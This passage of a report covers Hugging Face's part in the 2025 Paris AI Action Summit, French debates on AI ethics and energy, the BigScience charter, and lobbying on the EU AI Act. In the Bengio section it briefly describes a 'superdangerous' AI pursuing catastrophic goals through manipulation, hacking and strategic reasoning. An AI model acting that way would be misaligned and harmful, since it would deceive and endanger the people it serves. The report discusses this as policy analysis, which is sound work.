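| AI Energy Score | Staff built it with partners and took it to the summit | Active work |
| Final declaration | The company signed | Political endorsement |
| Current AI, a foundation | The company was a "supporter" and Delangue a "champion" | Endorsement, with no sum given |
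| Coalition for Sustainable AI | The company joined | Membership without binding duties |
| Panels and talks | Luccioni, Pistilli and Solaiman were on the programs | Individual participation |
| Official summit party | The company was a co-host | Sponsorship |
| ROOST, a safety-tools project | The company was not among the named founding partners | None established |

The most substantial item was the AI Energy Score, an energy label for AI models that Luccioni helped create. It started with a public ranking of 166 models on ten tasks, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025). The company planned to show it in Paris with Salesforce and Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. Hugging Face said the summit's organizers and the Paris Peace Forum had recognized the project, and Salesforce said the French government had too. The recognition brought publicity but did not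 require any developer to use the label. Companies could have their closed models tested without handing over the weights, and the team especially wanted to rate the proprietary products that millions of people use every day.

Current AI pays for AI projects in the public interest, such as new datasets, open-source tools and audits. It started with $400 million from the French government and other partners. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists Google and Salesforce as core partners and Hugging Face only as a supporter. According to Kahn's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025), this suggests that Hugging Face committed less money.

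Delangue also signed an open letter supporting the idea, along with Arthur Mensch of Mistral and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. The signatories asked for public datasets, more research on AI's effects on society, and incentives to develop smaller, open models that do less harm to the environment. The last request is close to Luccioni's advice and also suits Delangue's business, since developers share many such models on his platform.

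The Coalition for Sustainable AI brought governments, companies and researchers together to reduce AI's environmental impact. AI Magazine's *Revealed* and the Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* both list Hugging Face as a member. The French Ministry for the Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) counts 91 partners, while the United Nations Environment Programme (2025) counts more than 100. Data Center Dynamics' *Data center operators, suppliers and chip designers form Coalition for Sustainable AI* notes that the coalition has "no binding nor financial commitment", which made joining easy.

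ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) develops free software that helps online platforms detect and report child sexual abuse material. It had raised more than $27 million for its first four years. ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) names nine founding partners, including OpenAI, Google and Discord, but not Hugging Face. ROOST also thanked other supporters without naming them, so Hugging Face may have had a smaller part. Such tools might have helped Hugging Face with its later moderation problems.

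Luccioni was the most visible of the researchers. On February 7 she took part in a workshop on sustainable AI at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, according to Greentech Innovation's *Sommet mondial pour l'action sur l'IA* (2025). The next day, France 24 posted an interview with her, *Paris AI Summit* (2025), under the headline "Start of everything is transparency". The program in Project Syndicate's *AI Action Summit* lists her on a panel with Patrick Pouyanné, head of the oil company TotalEnergies. She was also due to speak about democracy and social justice at the École normale supérieure on February 11, according to ENS's *Sasha Luccioni*.

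Two of her colleagues had smaller roles. The organizers of SCAI's *ELEVATE, on the road to the Summit for Action on AI*, a Sorbonne event on February 4, announced Pistilli as a speaker. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society, listed Solaiman for an event on holding developers of open models accountable. The French summit envoy, Anne Bouverot, was to give the keynote.

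Hugging Face also co-hosted the summit's official party on the evening of February 11 with OpenAI, the French start-up H Company and the Paris start-up campus Station F, as announced in Station F's *AI Action Summit Party* (2025). The party gave Hugging Face access to officials and executives, but co-hosting it is not evidence that the company agreed with OpenAI about AI's risks.

### What the declaration promised

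The Élysée, the French president's office, released the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* on February 11, 2025. Hugging Face is the only individual company listed as a signatory. The others are countries, international bodies, research institutions and associations.

The signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and wanted to avoid market concentration. They said their practical work focused on open AI models "in compliance with countries frameworks". That condition leaves each government free to restrict open models, so Hugging Face gained political support from the text but no legal protection for publishing weights.

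The signatories noted that leaders had discussed AI and energy at one of these summits for the first time. They welcomed a new observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They set no emissions target and did not ask developers to publish their models' energy use, information Luccioni has spent years trying to obtain.

The summit statement's signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. They promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. They did not mention extinction or loss of control, nor did they name discrimination or surveillance. A footnote limits the statement to civilian uses of AI.

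The signature is a formal act of the company, unlike a researcher's talk or Delangue's letter. The text Hugging Face signed praises the two earlier summits, which had concentrated on the risks that Mitchell and Luccioni thought overstated. But the text was a compromise among dozens of governments, so the company does not necessarily agree with everything in it.

Sixty-one countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025). The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

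Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* notes that the United States gave no official reason for not signing the declaration. Vice President JD Vance had attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" in his summit speech, and he was reluctant to cooperate with China, according to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*. The British government cited the national interest, and a spokesperson mentioned concerns about national security and global governance. Britain still joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which suggests that the declaration's environmental aims were not why it declined to sign.

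### Two kinds of disappointment

People who fear extinction from AI had good reason to object to the summit's outcome. Only governments can make rules that bind competing companies across countries, and they had few other occasions to discuss such rules together. The Paris declaration contains no safety standards of the kind Amodei called for in 2026, and its signatories only "note" the commitments made in Seoul, without explaining how anyone would check whether companies kept them.

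Delegates had access to a long international report on AI safety led by Bengio. ITU's *AI Action Summit report*, published on a United Nations website, says a former Chinese ambassador to Britain summed up Bengio's report as "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). It also calls Bengio's work "somewhat out of kilter" with a meeting that "looked to tools not rules". ROOST is a good example of this preference for tools. Bengio's report also discussed open weights at length and acknowledged the importance of open source, so governments could have paid more attention to severe risks without turning against Hugging Face's business.

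A stronger declaration might have achieved little, because most leading AI companies are American and the United States would not sign even this mild one. Still, the neglected risks became relevant to Hugging Face with the attack of July 2026.

Supporters of open source were much happier. Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit* says that governments at Bletchley had treated open-source AI as a risk, whereas in Paris there was growing recognition that openness is essential to safety. Mozilla had gone to the summit to argue for this. The declaration only partly supports Mozilla's claim, because the signatories favored both openness and safety but did not say that one is necessary for the other.

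Many campaigners against AI's present harms were also disappointed. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch asked whether the summit was a missed opportunity and complained that European leaders wanted to copy the United States by spending billions on AI and easing regulation. It accused the Coalition for Sustainable AI of only pretending to be determined to address the climate crisis. Most of the attention the summit drew away from extinction risk seems to have gone to investment and national competition rather than discrimination or pollution.

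### Influence on the outcome

Several of the summit's results matched the researchers' priorities. Governments discussed energy, favored open models, and backed a foundation that wanted to pay for audits and measure AI's environmental impact. Martin Tisné, the French envoy who founded Current AI, also supported small models built for particular uses. His reasons, similar to Luccioni's, were that these models use less energy and that developers can more easily check them for bias.

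French officials had their own reasons to support this. France already had a national AI strategy, and open models offered its companies a way to compete with larger American rivals. The Coalition for Sustainable AI says the French government started it with two United Nations agencies. The coalition is part of a wider environmental group that dates from 2021.

Macron used France's low-carbon nuclear electricity to attract data centers, with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". A country that follows this approach can still use far more electricity for AI every year. Luccioni also wants cleaner electricity, but she wants companies to use less of it by choosing smaller models.

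The strongest evidence that Hugging Face influenced the summit is the official recognition of the AI Energy Score, because its staff had helped build it. Showing influence on the declaration would require drafts or records of the preparatory groups. If a proposal from Luccioni or Solaiman appeared in a later draft, historians could credit them with influencing the text, not just with sharing the hosts' opinions.

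### What became of the promises

The declaration had few practical measures from the start, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more such summits.

The summit series continued in February 2026, when India hosted the AI Impact Summit. ThePrint's *'Technology with humanity'* (2026) reports that Macron told delegates France and India would develop a framework combining innovation with responsibility. The plan continued the themes of Paris but added no deadline for judging progress.

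Current AI has produced the clearest results. By mid-2026 it had made its first grants, $3.2 million for four organizations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. Some of the money pays for datasets in more than 50 African languages and for tools to audit AI systems. The grants came to less than 1% of the $400 million announced in Paris. The foundation hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, but total commitments were still only a little above the original $400 million.

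The foundation had also worked with the Indian government's language unit on Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI offline in 22 Indian languages. In Geneva it launched Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that ten organizations, including Hugging Face, built in seven weeks from open-source parts. The chatbot uses Apertus, a Swiss language model, and is the first result of a 12-month project to build a complete public AI product, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. Hugging Face's part in Alpha Chat is more concrete than its endorsement in Paris, but the prototype does not yet show that a public service can compete with commercial ones.

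The AI Energy Score remained voluntary and still did not cover some of the most popular commercial products, which its creators had especially hoped to rate. There has been more activity on small models. Digital Watch's *Smaller Footprint Bigger Impact Building Sustainable AI for the Future* describes one example, the Resilient AI Challenge, an international competition for compressed, energy-efficient models.

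ROOST began to work with people from the other side of the dispute on a present harm, chatbots encouraging young people to kill themselves. In July 2026, ROOST and Mila, the Montréal institute that Bengio founded, released an early version of an open-source program that stops chatbots from doing this (Mila, 2026).

The signatories also supported a United Nations dialogue on AI governance. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, with representatives of more than 170 countries, according to EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). The Paris summit deserves only limited credit, because the UN General Assembly had adopted the agreement behind the dialogue before the summit took place.

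## Hugging Face researchers in French-language and European debate

In early February 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris, the public radio station France Culture broadcast a program on general AI called "From Weak AI to Strong AI: Paranoia". Pistilli was a guest, along with the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and the engineer and author Axel Cypel, according to Sorbonne University's *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast* (2025). The program covered whether there was an agreed definition of such AI and good reason to worry about it. This seems to be the closest Hugging Face's researchers have come to debating extinction in French. In French they have mostly discussed energy, language and human values.

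### What they said in French

Pistilli is Italian and made her career in Paris. Her website lists appearances on BFMTV, TF1 and France 24. She gave a talk in Grenoble in November 2022 on the ethics of general and narrow AI, and another in Nancy that December on BigScience's approach to ethics.

In early 2025 Pistilli posted on the social network Bluesky about several other appearances. On France 5's *En société*, she helped trace the history of AI and raised the question "what is our added value?" if AI can surpass people at certain tasks. She told the magazine Philonomist that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was "a pony in the land of unicorns", a play on the nickname for start-ups worth more than $1 billion. In her view, the embargo on advanced chips had forced DeepSeek to develop AI that uses fewer resources. At a public event in Paris city hall, she spoke about how ethics can connect regulation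 with engineering.

Luccioni earned her first two degrees in Paris and her doctorate at UQAM, a French-language university in Montréal, according to her *CV*. In September 2023 the Canadian research organization CIFAR published her report on the environmental impact of language models. In the French announcement by Sandusky (2023), Luccioni said she was enthusiastic about what the models could do for science and society, but warned that their effects on the climate "could be immense" if companies developed them without oversight.

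A year later she told the French news agency AFP that "we are accelerating the climate crisis", in an interview carried in TRT World's *Why are climate experts warning about AI?*. She recommended "energy sobriety", a common phrase in French environmental policy, by which she meant choosing the right tool and using it sparingly, not rejecting AI. She also said generative AI uses 30 times as much energy as a search engine. That ratio does not hold for every product, since Google's later figure for a median Gemini prompt is slightly below its 2009 figure for a search.

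In January 2025 Luccioni took up a one-year chair in social justice and AI, according to Obvia's *Dr. Sasha Luccioni appointed Chair, Social Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Obvia, a Québec research network, runs the chair with the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, Université Laval and the Abeona Foundation. In her June lecture for the chair, she argued that sustainability should include social and economic effects as well as ecological ones, according to the ENS Foundation's *Exploring Ethics and AI*.

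Wolf and Delangue are French, but their widely reported statements about AI are in English. On a 2023 World Economic Forum podcast, for example, Wolf presented HuggingChat as an open-source alternative to ChatGPT.

The bluntest French rejection of warnings about AI came from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, who told Le Monde and the radio station France Inter in February 2026 that such warnings from Altman and Amodei were "mostly distraction tactics". He considered AI's influence on people's opinions and votes the real near-term danger. Mistral competes with both men's companies, so he had a commercial reason to play down their warnings. Pistilli now works on Mistral's science team, after nearly four years at Hugging Face, but she does not necessarily share his opinion.

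### Pistilli's objection to general-purpose AI

Pistilli set out her own case against AGI before ChatGPT existed, in *What lies behind AGI* (2022), an English-language article for the French journal *Éthique et Numérique*. Her main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI advertised as a general-purpose tool for virtually any task in English.

Pistilli argues mainly that people cannot judge a tool morally unless they know what it is for. Someone assessing a translation program can ask who will use it and how a mistranslation would harm them. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses, and people keep finding new ones. She concludes that nobody can identify all its risks or effectively control its use.

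Pistilli also objected to large models on grounds of fairness, because companies rely on badly paid workers to label the data and the models spread one culture. English made up 93% of GPT-3's training data, while French came second with 1.8%. She feared that a few American companies would export their values along with their products. She preferred narrow AI, built for a particular task, because each community could then adapt a system to its own needs.

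In her doctoral thesis, *For an ethics of conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Pistilli (2024) also favours narrow systems, arguing that they are easier to oversee ethically and to control technically.

If the argument about purpose means that nobody should build general tools, it would also rule out computers, which have no single purpose and whose uses societies judge one at a time. But Pistilli is right that a developer cannot fully test a system whose abilities nobody can list. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction make the same point, although they worry about what the system itself might do, while her examples are fake news, spam and other misuse by people.

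Pistilli has also questioned people who dismiss AI. When she announced a 2025 paper on claims about language models, she wrote that a person's position "likely stems from psychological biases", whether that person expects AGI soon or sees the models as fancy autocomplete. In 2022 she and the philosopher Michel Puech edited a journal issue in which, according to their *Introduction*, one contributor asked whether the use of robots at work could threaten the human species if it went beyond serving people.

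### Value pluralism and the BigScience charter

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, such as freedom and equality, which can conflict and cannot be reduced to a single supreme value. In *Good corporations, AI ethics and value pluralism with Giada Pistilli*, an interview on The Good Robot podcast, Pistilli described it as accepting that no set of values is superior to the others.

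She also gave the example of feminists in France, who disagree about secularism. Many French people think secularism should keep religious symbols out of public spaces, an interpretation that excludes many Muslim women. A developer who trained a chatbot to "support secularism" or "support women" would therefore have to take a side.

BigScience faced a similar difficulty when it built BLOOM with researchers from many countries. Pistilli coordinated the writing of the project's ethical charter, according to Polytechnique Insights. Participants proposed values in a shared document and discussed them every two weeks for months. Specialists in ethics and law then revised the text.

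The project looked for a moral theory to guide the charter. In *Social Context of LLMs* (2022), the Hugging Face researchers Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis explain why they set aside three Western traditions, namely virtue ethics (good character), utilitarianism (the best overall consequences) and deontology (duties). They thought each tradition works toward a single definition of values. They chose instead the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different views confront each other until they reach a balance.

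BigScience's charter distinguishes values that matter for their own sake from the means of achieving them. The project could replace the means if they stopped working.

| Value | What the project promised |
|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Cooperation between computer science, linguistics, law, philosophy and other fields |
| Diversity | A model that handles many languages from the start |
| Reproducibility | Shared progress reports and tools for examining the project's models |
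| Openness | Explanations for the public, especially communities that contributed data |
| Responsibility | Tools to measure and reduce carbon emissions, and a legal guide for researchers |

BigScience tried to make decisions by consensus, which it distinguished from unanimity. Participants kept talking until they had dealt with every major objection, but not everyone had to agree. In a few cases they could not reach consensus and asked a core organizer to decide.

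The charter influenced the project's other documents. *BigScience* (2022), a case study that Pistilli co-wrote, says the charter shaped all the processes involved in training BLOOM. *Stronger Together* (2023), by Pistilli, Muñoz Ferrandis, Jernite and Mitchell, is about connecting such charters with licenses and technical documentation. Pistilli told The Good Robot that ethical frameworks are often criticized as too general. She proposes turning values into something more specific, such as BLOOM's license or a model card.

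This account has two weaknesses. First, Jernite and colleagues wanted an approach that was "agnostic on value definitions", but the charter forbids discrimination. That choice is reasonable but not neutral, since people who reject equality could not find their values in the charter. Second, the people who agreed on the charter had chosen to join an open research project. BigScience counted more than 900 researchers from 50 countries, but their consensus does not establish what everyone else wants from AI.

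### Who speaks for humanity?

Value pluralism is a good reason to be suspicious when an executive claims to know what is best for humanity. It is also a reason to doubt calculations that convert every outcome into a single number, such as lives saved, because a pluralist may deny that freedom or a language can be exchanged for lives at a fixed rate.

Pluralism is not a reason to ignore extinction. Nearly all people need to be alive to pursue their values, even when those values are incompatible, and the charter's definition of harmony "presupposes the coexistence of multiple parties". The disagreement is more likely to be about remedies. A ban on publishing powerful models might reduce the risk to everyone, but it would also leave speakers of Catalan, in which GPT-3 performed poorly, more dependent on foreign companies. A pluralist would want those speakers to have a say in the decision.

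### Bengio and the debate in Québec

Bengio is the most prominent French-speaking scientist to warn of extinction. He opened a series of interdisciplinary dialogues on the major risks of generative AI, which Obvia published in French with the research consortium IVADO. In the English edition, *Interdisciplinary Dialogues*, Lyse Langlois summarizes his view that AI could reach human-level intelligence within about two decades.

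On his website, Bengio avoids the difficulty of defining AGI by calling an AI "superhuman" if it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. He calls a superhuman AI "superdangerous" if having goals with catastrophic consequences would make it a serious threat to humanity. Skills that could make an AI superdangerous include strategic reasoning, manipulation, hacking and inventing new technologies.

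Researchers can test some of these skills, so the definition partly addresses the complaint that extinction scenarios are too vague to study. But "vast array" is imprecise, and testing a system's hacking ability does not reveal its goals.

Bengio adds that an AI need not be completely general to become a major threat. This is a problem for Pistilli's preference for narrow AI, since a system built only to break into computers could do enormous damage despite having a clear purpose. She could reply that a clear purpose makes the danger easier to recognize, so a government could restrict that system without having to predict everything a general model might do.

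The two sides in Québec have worked with some of the same institutions. Obvia published the dialogues and also supports Luccioni's chair. BetaKit reports that Bengio's institute, Mila, is among the first organizations to work with her new firm. In early 2025, Pistilli attended a meeting of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI at the OECD in Paris. These contacts do not seem to have led to a public debate about extinction between Bengio and Hugging Face's staff.

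### The 2023 paper on the EU AI Act

Hugging Face's lobbying in Europe has been about the duties of people who publish models. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act covered high-risk systems on the market, so a model on its own would usually have been exempt. The European Parliament then added rules for foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks.

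On July 26, 2023, Hugging Face replied with a joint paper with Creative Commons, GitHub, Open Future, EleutherAI and LAION, which publishes large datasets, according to Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023). They wrote for the negotiators from the Parliament, the Commission and the member states who would agree on the final law. In *Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act*, Muñoz Ferrandis (2023) presented the paper as a call for a clearer legal framework.

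The six organizations wanted regulation but thought the Parliament had designed its rules for large companies. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, the full paper, gives several examples:

- Developers would have to run a quality management system, which requires specialized staff and a definite final product.
- They might have to pay independent auditors, although outsiders can already examine an open model.
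- They would have to keep documents for ten years. EleutherAI itself had spent nearly three years as a group of volunteers with no legal status.

The paper also defends openness with an argument about a present harm, not extinction. The app Lensa produced sexualized pictures of women. It relied on Stable Diffusion, whose training data was public, so a reporter could find images in the data that encouraged this behavior.

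The Parliament wanted developers to record the energy their models used. The six organizations objected that only whoever runs the computers can measure this accurately, and they left energy out of the basic duties they proposed for all foundation models. But Luccioni's work on BLOOM shows that an estimate can still be useful, so the law could have asked small developers for one.

### What the final law exempts

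The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Some of its contents match the paper's requests.

| Request in 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Define AI components | No formal definition, though an explanatory passage gives examples |
| Exempt collaborative development and sharing in public repositories | Exemptions for many open-source systems and components; sharing in a repository does not count as commercial by itself |
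| Support an AI Office | An AI Office inside the Commission |
| Allow limited real-world testing under the research exemption | The research exemption excludes real-world testing |
| Give most foundation models lighter duties and reserve the strictest for some | Basic duties for general-purpose models and extra ones for those with "systemic risk" |

Developers of general-purpose models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on a model if they publish it under a free license, along with its weights and information about its design and use. They must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

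Energy use is one of the items in the technical documentation, so the exemption also lets a developer publish an open model without giving regulators a figure for its energy consumption. Luccioni had asked for more disclosure, and on this point the exemption her employer sought works against that request.

Open models with systemic risk get none of these exemptions, as Linux Foundation's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. BLOOM falls well below it. Its chips could each do at most about 312 trillion calculations a second, so even at full speed the final training run could not have exceeded:

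1,082,990 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

That is about an eighth of the threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, so a low figure does not guarantee an exemption.

The law therefore regulates most open models lightly and keeps stricter rules for the ones most likely to worry Bengio. This is close to the compromise the six organizations wanted, but it does not solve the problem that nobody can recall published weights.

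Researchers may also have more duties under the AI Act than they expect. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) notes that scientists often publish their models and code on sites such as Hugging Face alongside a paper. The Act is meant to exempt scientific research, but its drafters did not account for this practice, and the paper warns that some researchers could be liable.

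### The 2025 code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the law. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and includes loss of control among the dangers that developers must assess. Bengio, who had warned about such dangers, chaired one of the groups that drafted the code.

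Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains how to use the code and the Commission's other guidance, and includes an interactive tool for working out which duties apply. The company's more general *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* recommends Hugging Face's model cards and dataset cards as ways to prepare. The advice is useful, and it also encourages developers to keep using Hugging Face.

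### Evidence of influence

The matches between the 2023 paper and the final Act are weaker evidence of the paper's influence than they seem, because the Parliament's draft already contained an AI Office and protections for open repositories. The six organizations mainly asked negotiators to keep or improve them. Their request for real-world testing failed. The paper most plausibly influenced the Act's two levels of duties, since the Parliament had proposed a single set for all foundation models, but other organizations and governments were lobbying too. A negotiator's notes or a draft that borrowed the paper's wording would be much stronger evidence.

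BLOOM features in official French advice on AI. On February 20, 2023, before either of that year's warnings about AI, the minister for digital affairs asked the national pilot committee for digital ethics (CNPEN) to examine generative AI. The committee's opinion, *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), includes a chapter on ecological issues. The English edition, from the national ethics committee (CCNE, 2024), says that enthusiasm for ChatGPT often came at the expense of other models, such as "the European BLOOM model", and describes AGI as part of the "vision — or fiction" of OpenAI's leaders.

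The mention of BLOOM shows that the committee knew of the project and considered it European, although an American company had helped organize it. The chapter on ecology and the doubts about AGI resemble Luccioni's and Pistilli's arguments, but many other researchers held similar views, so the resemblance does not show that either of them persuaded the committee.

Hugging Face's influence on developers is easier to establish. The Linux Foundation says its guidance on the AI Act builds on the guide by Bruna Trevelin, Kaffee and Jernite of Hugging Face. That guide came out after lawmakers had settled the Act's text, so it could affect how developers comply with the Act but not what it requires.
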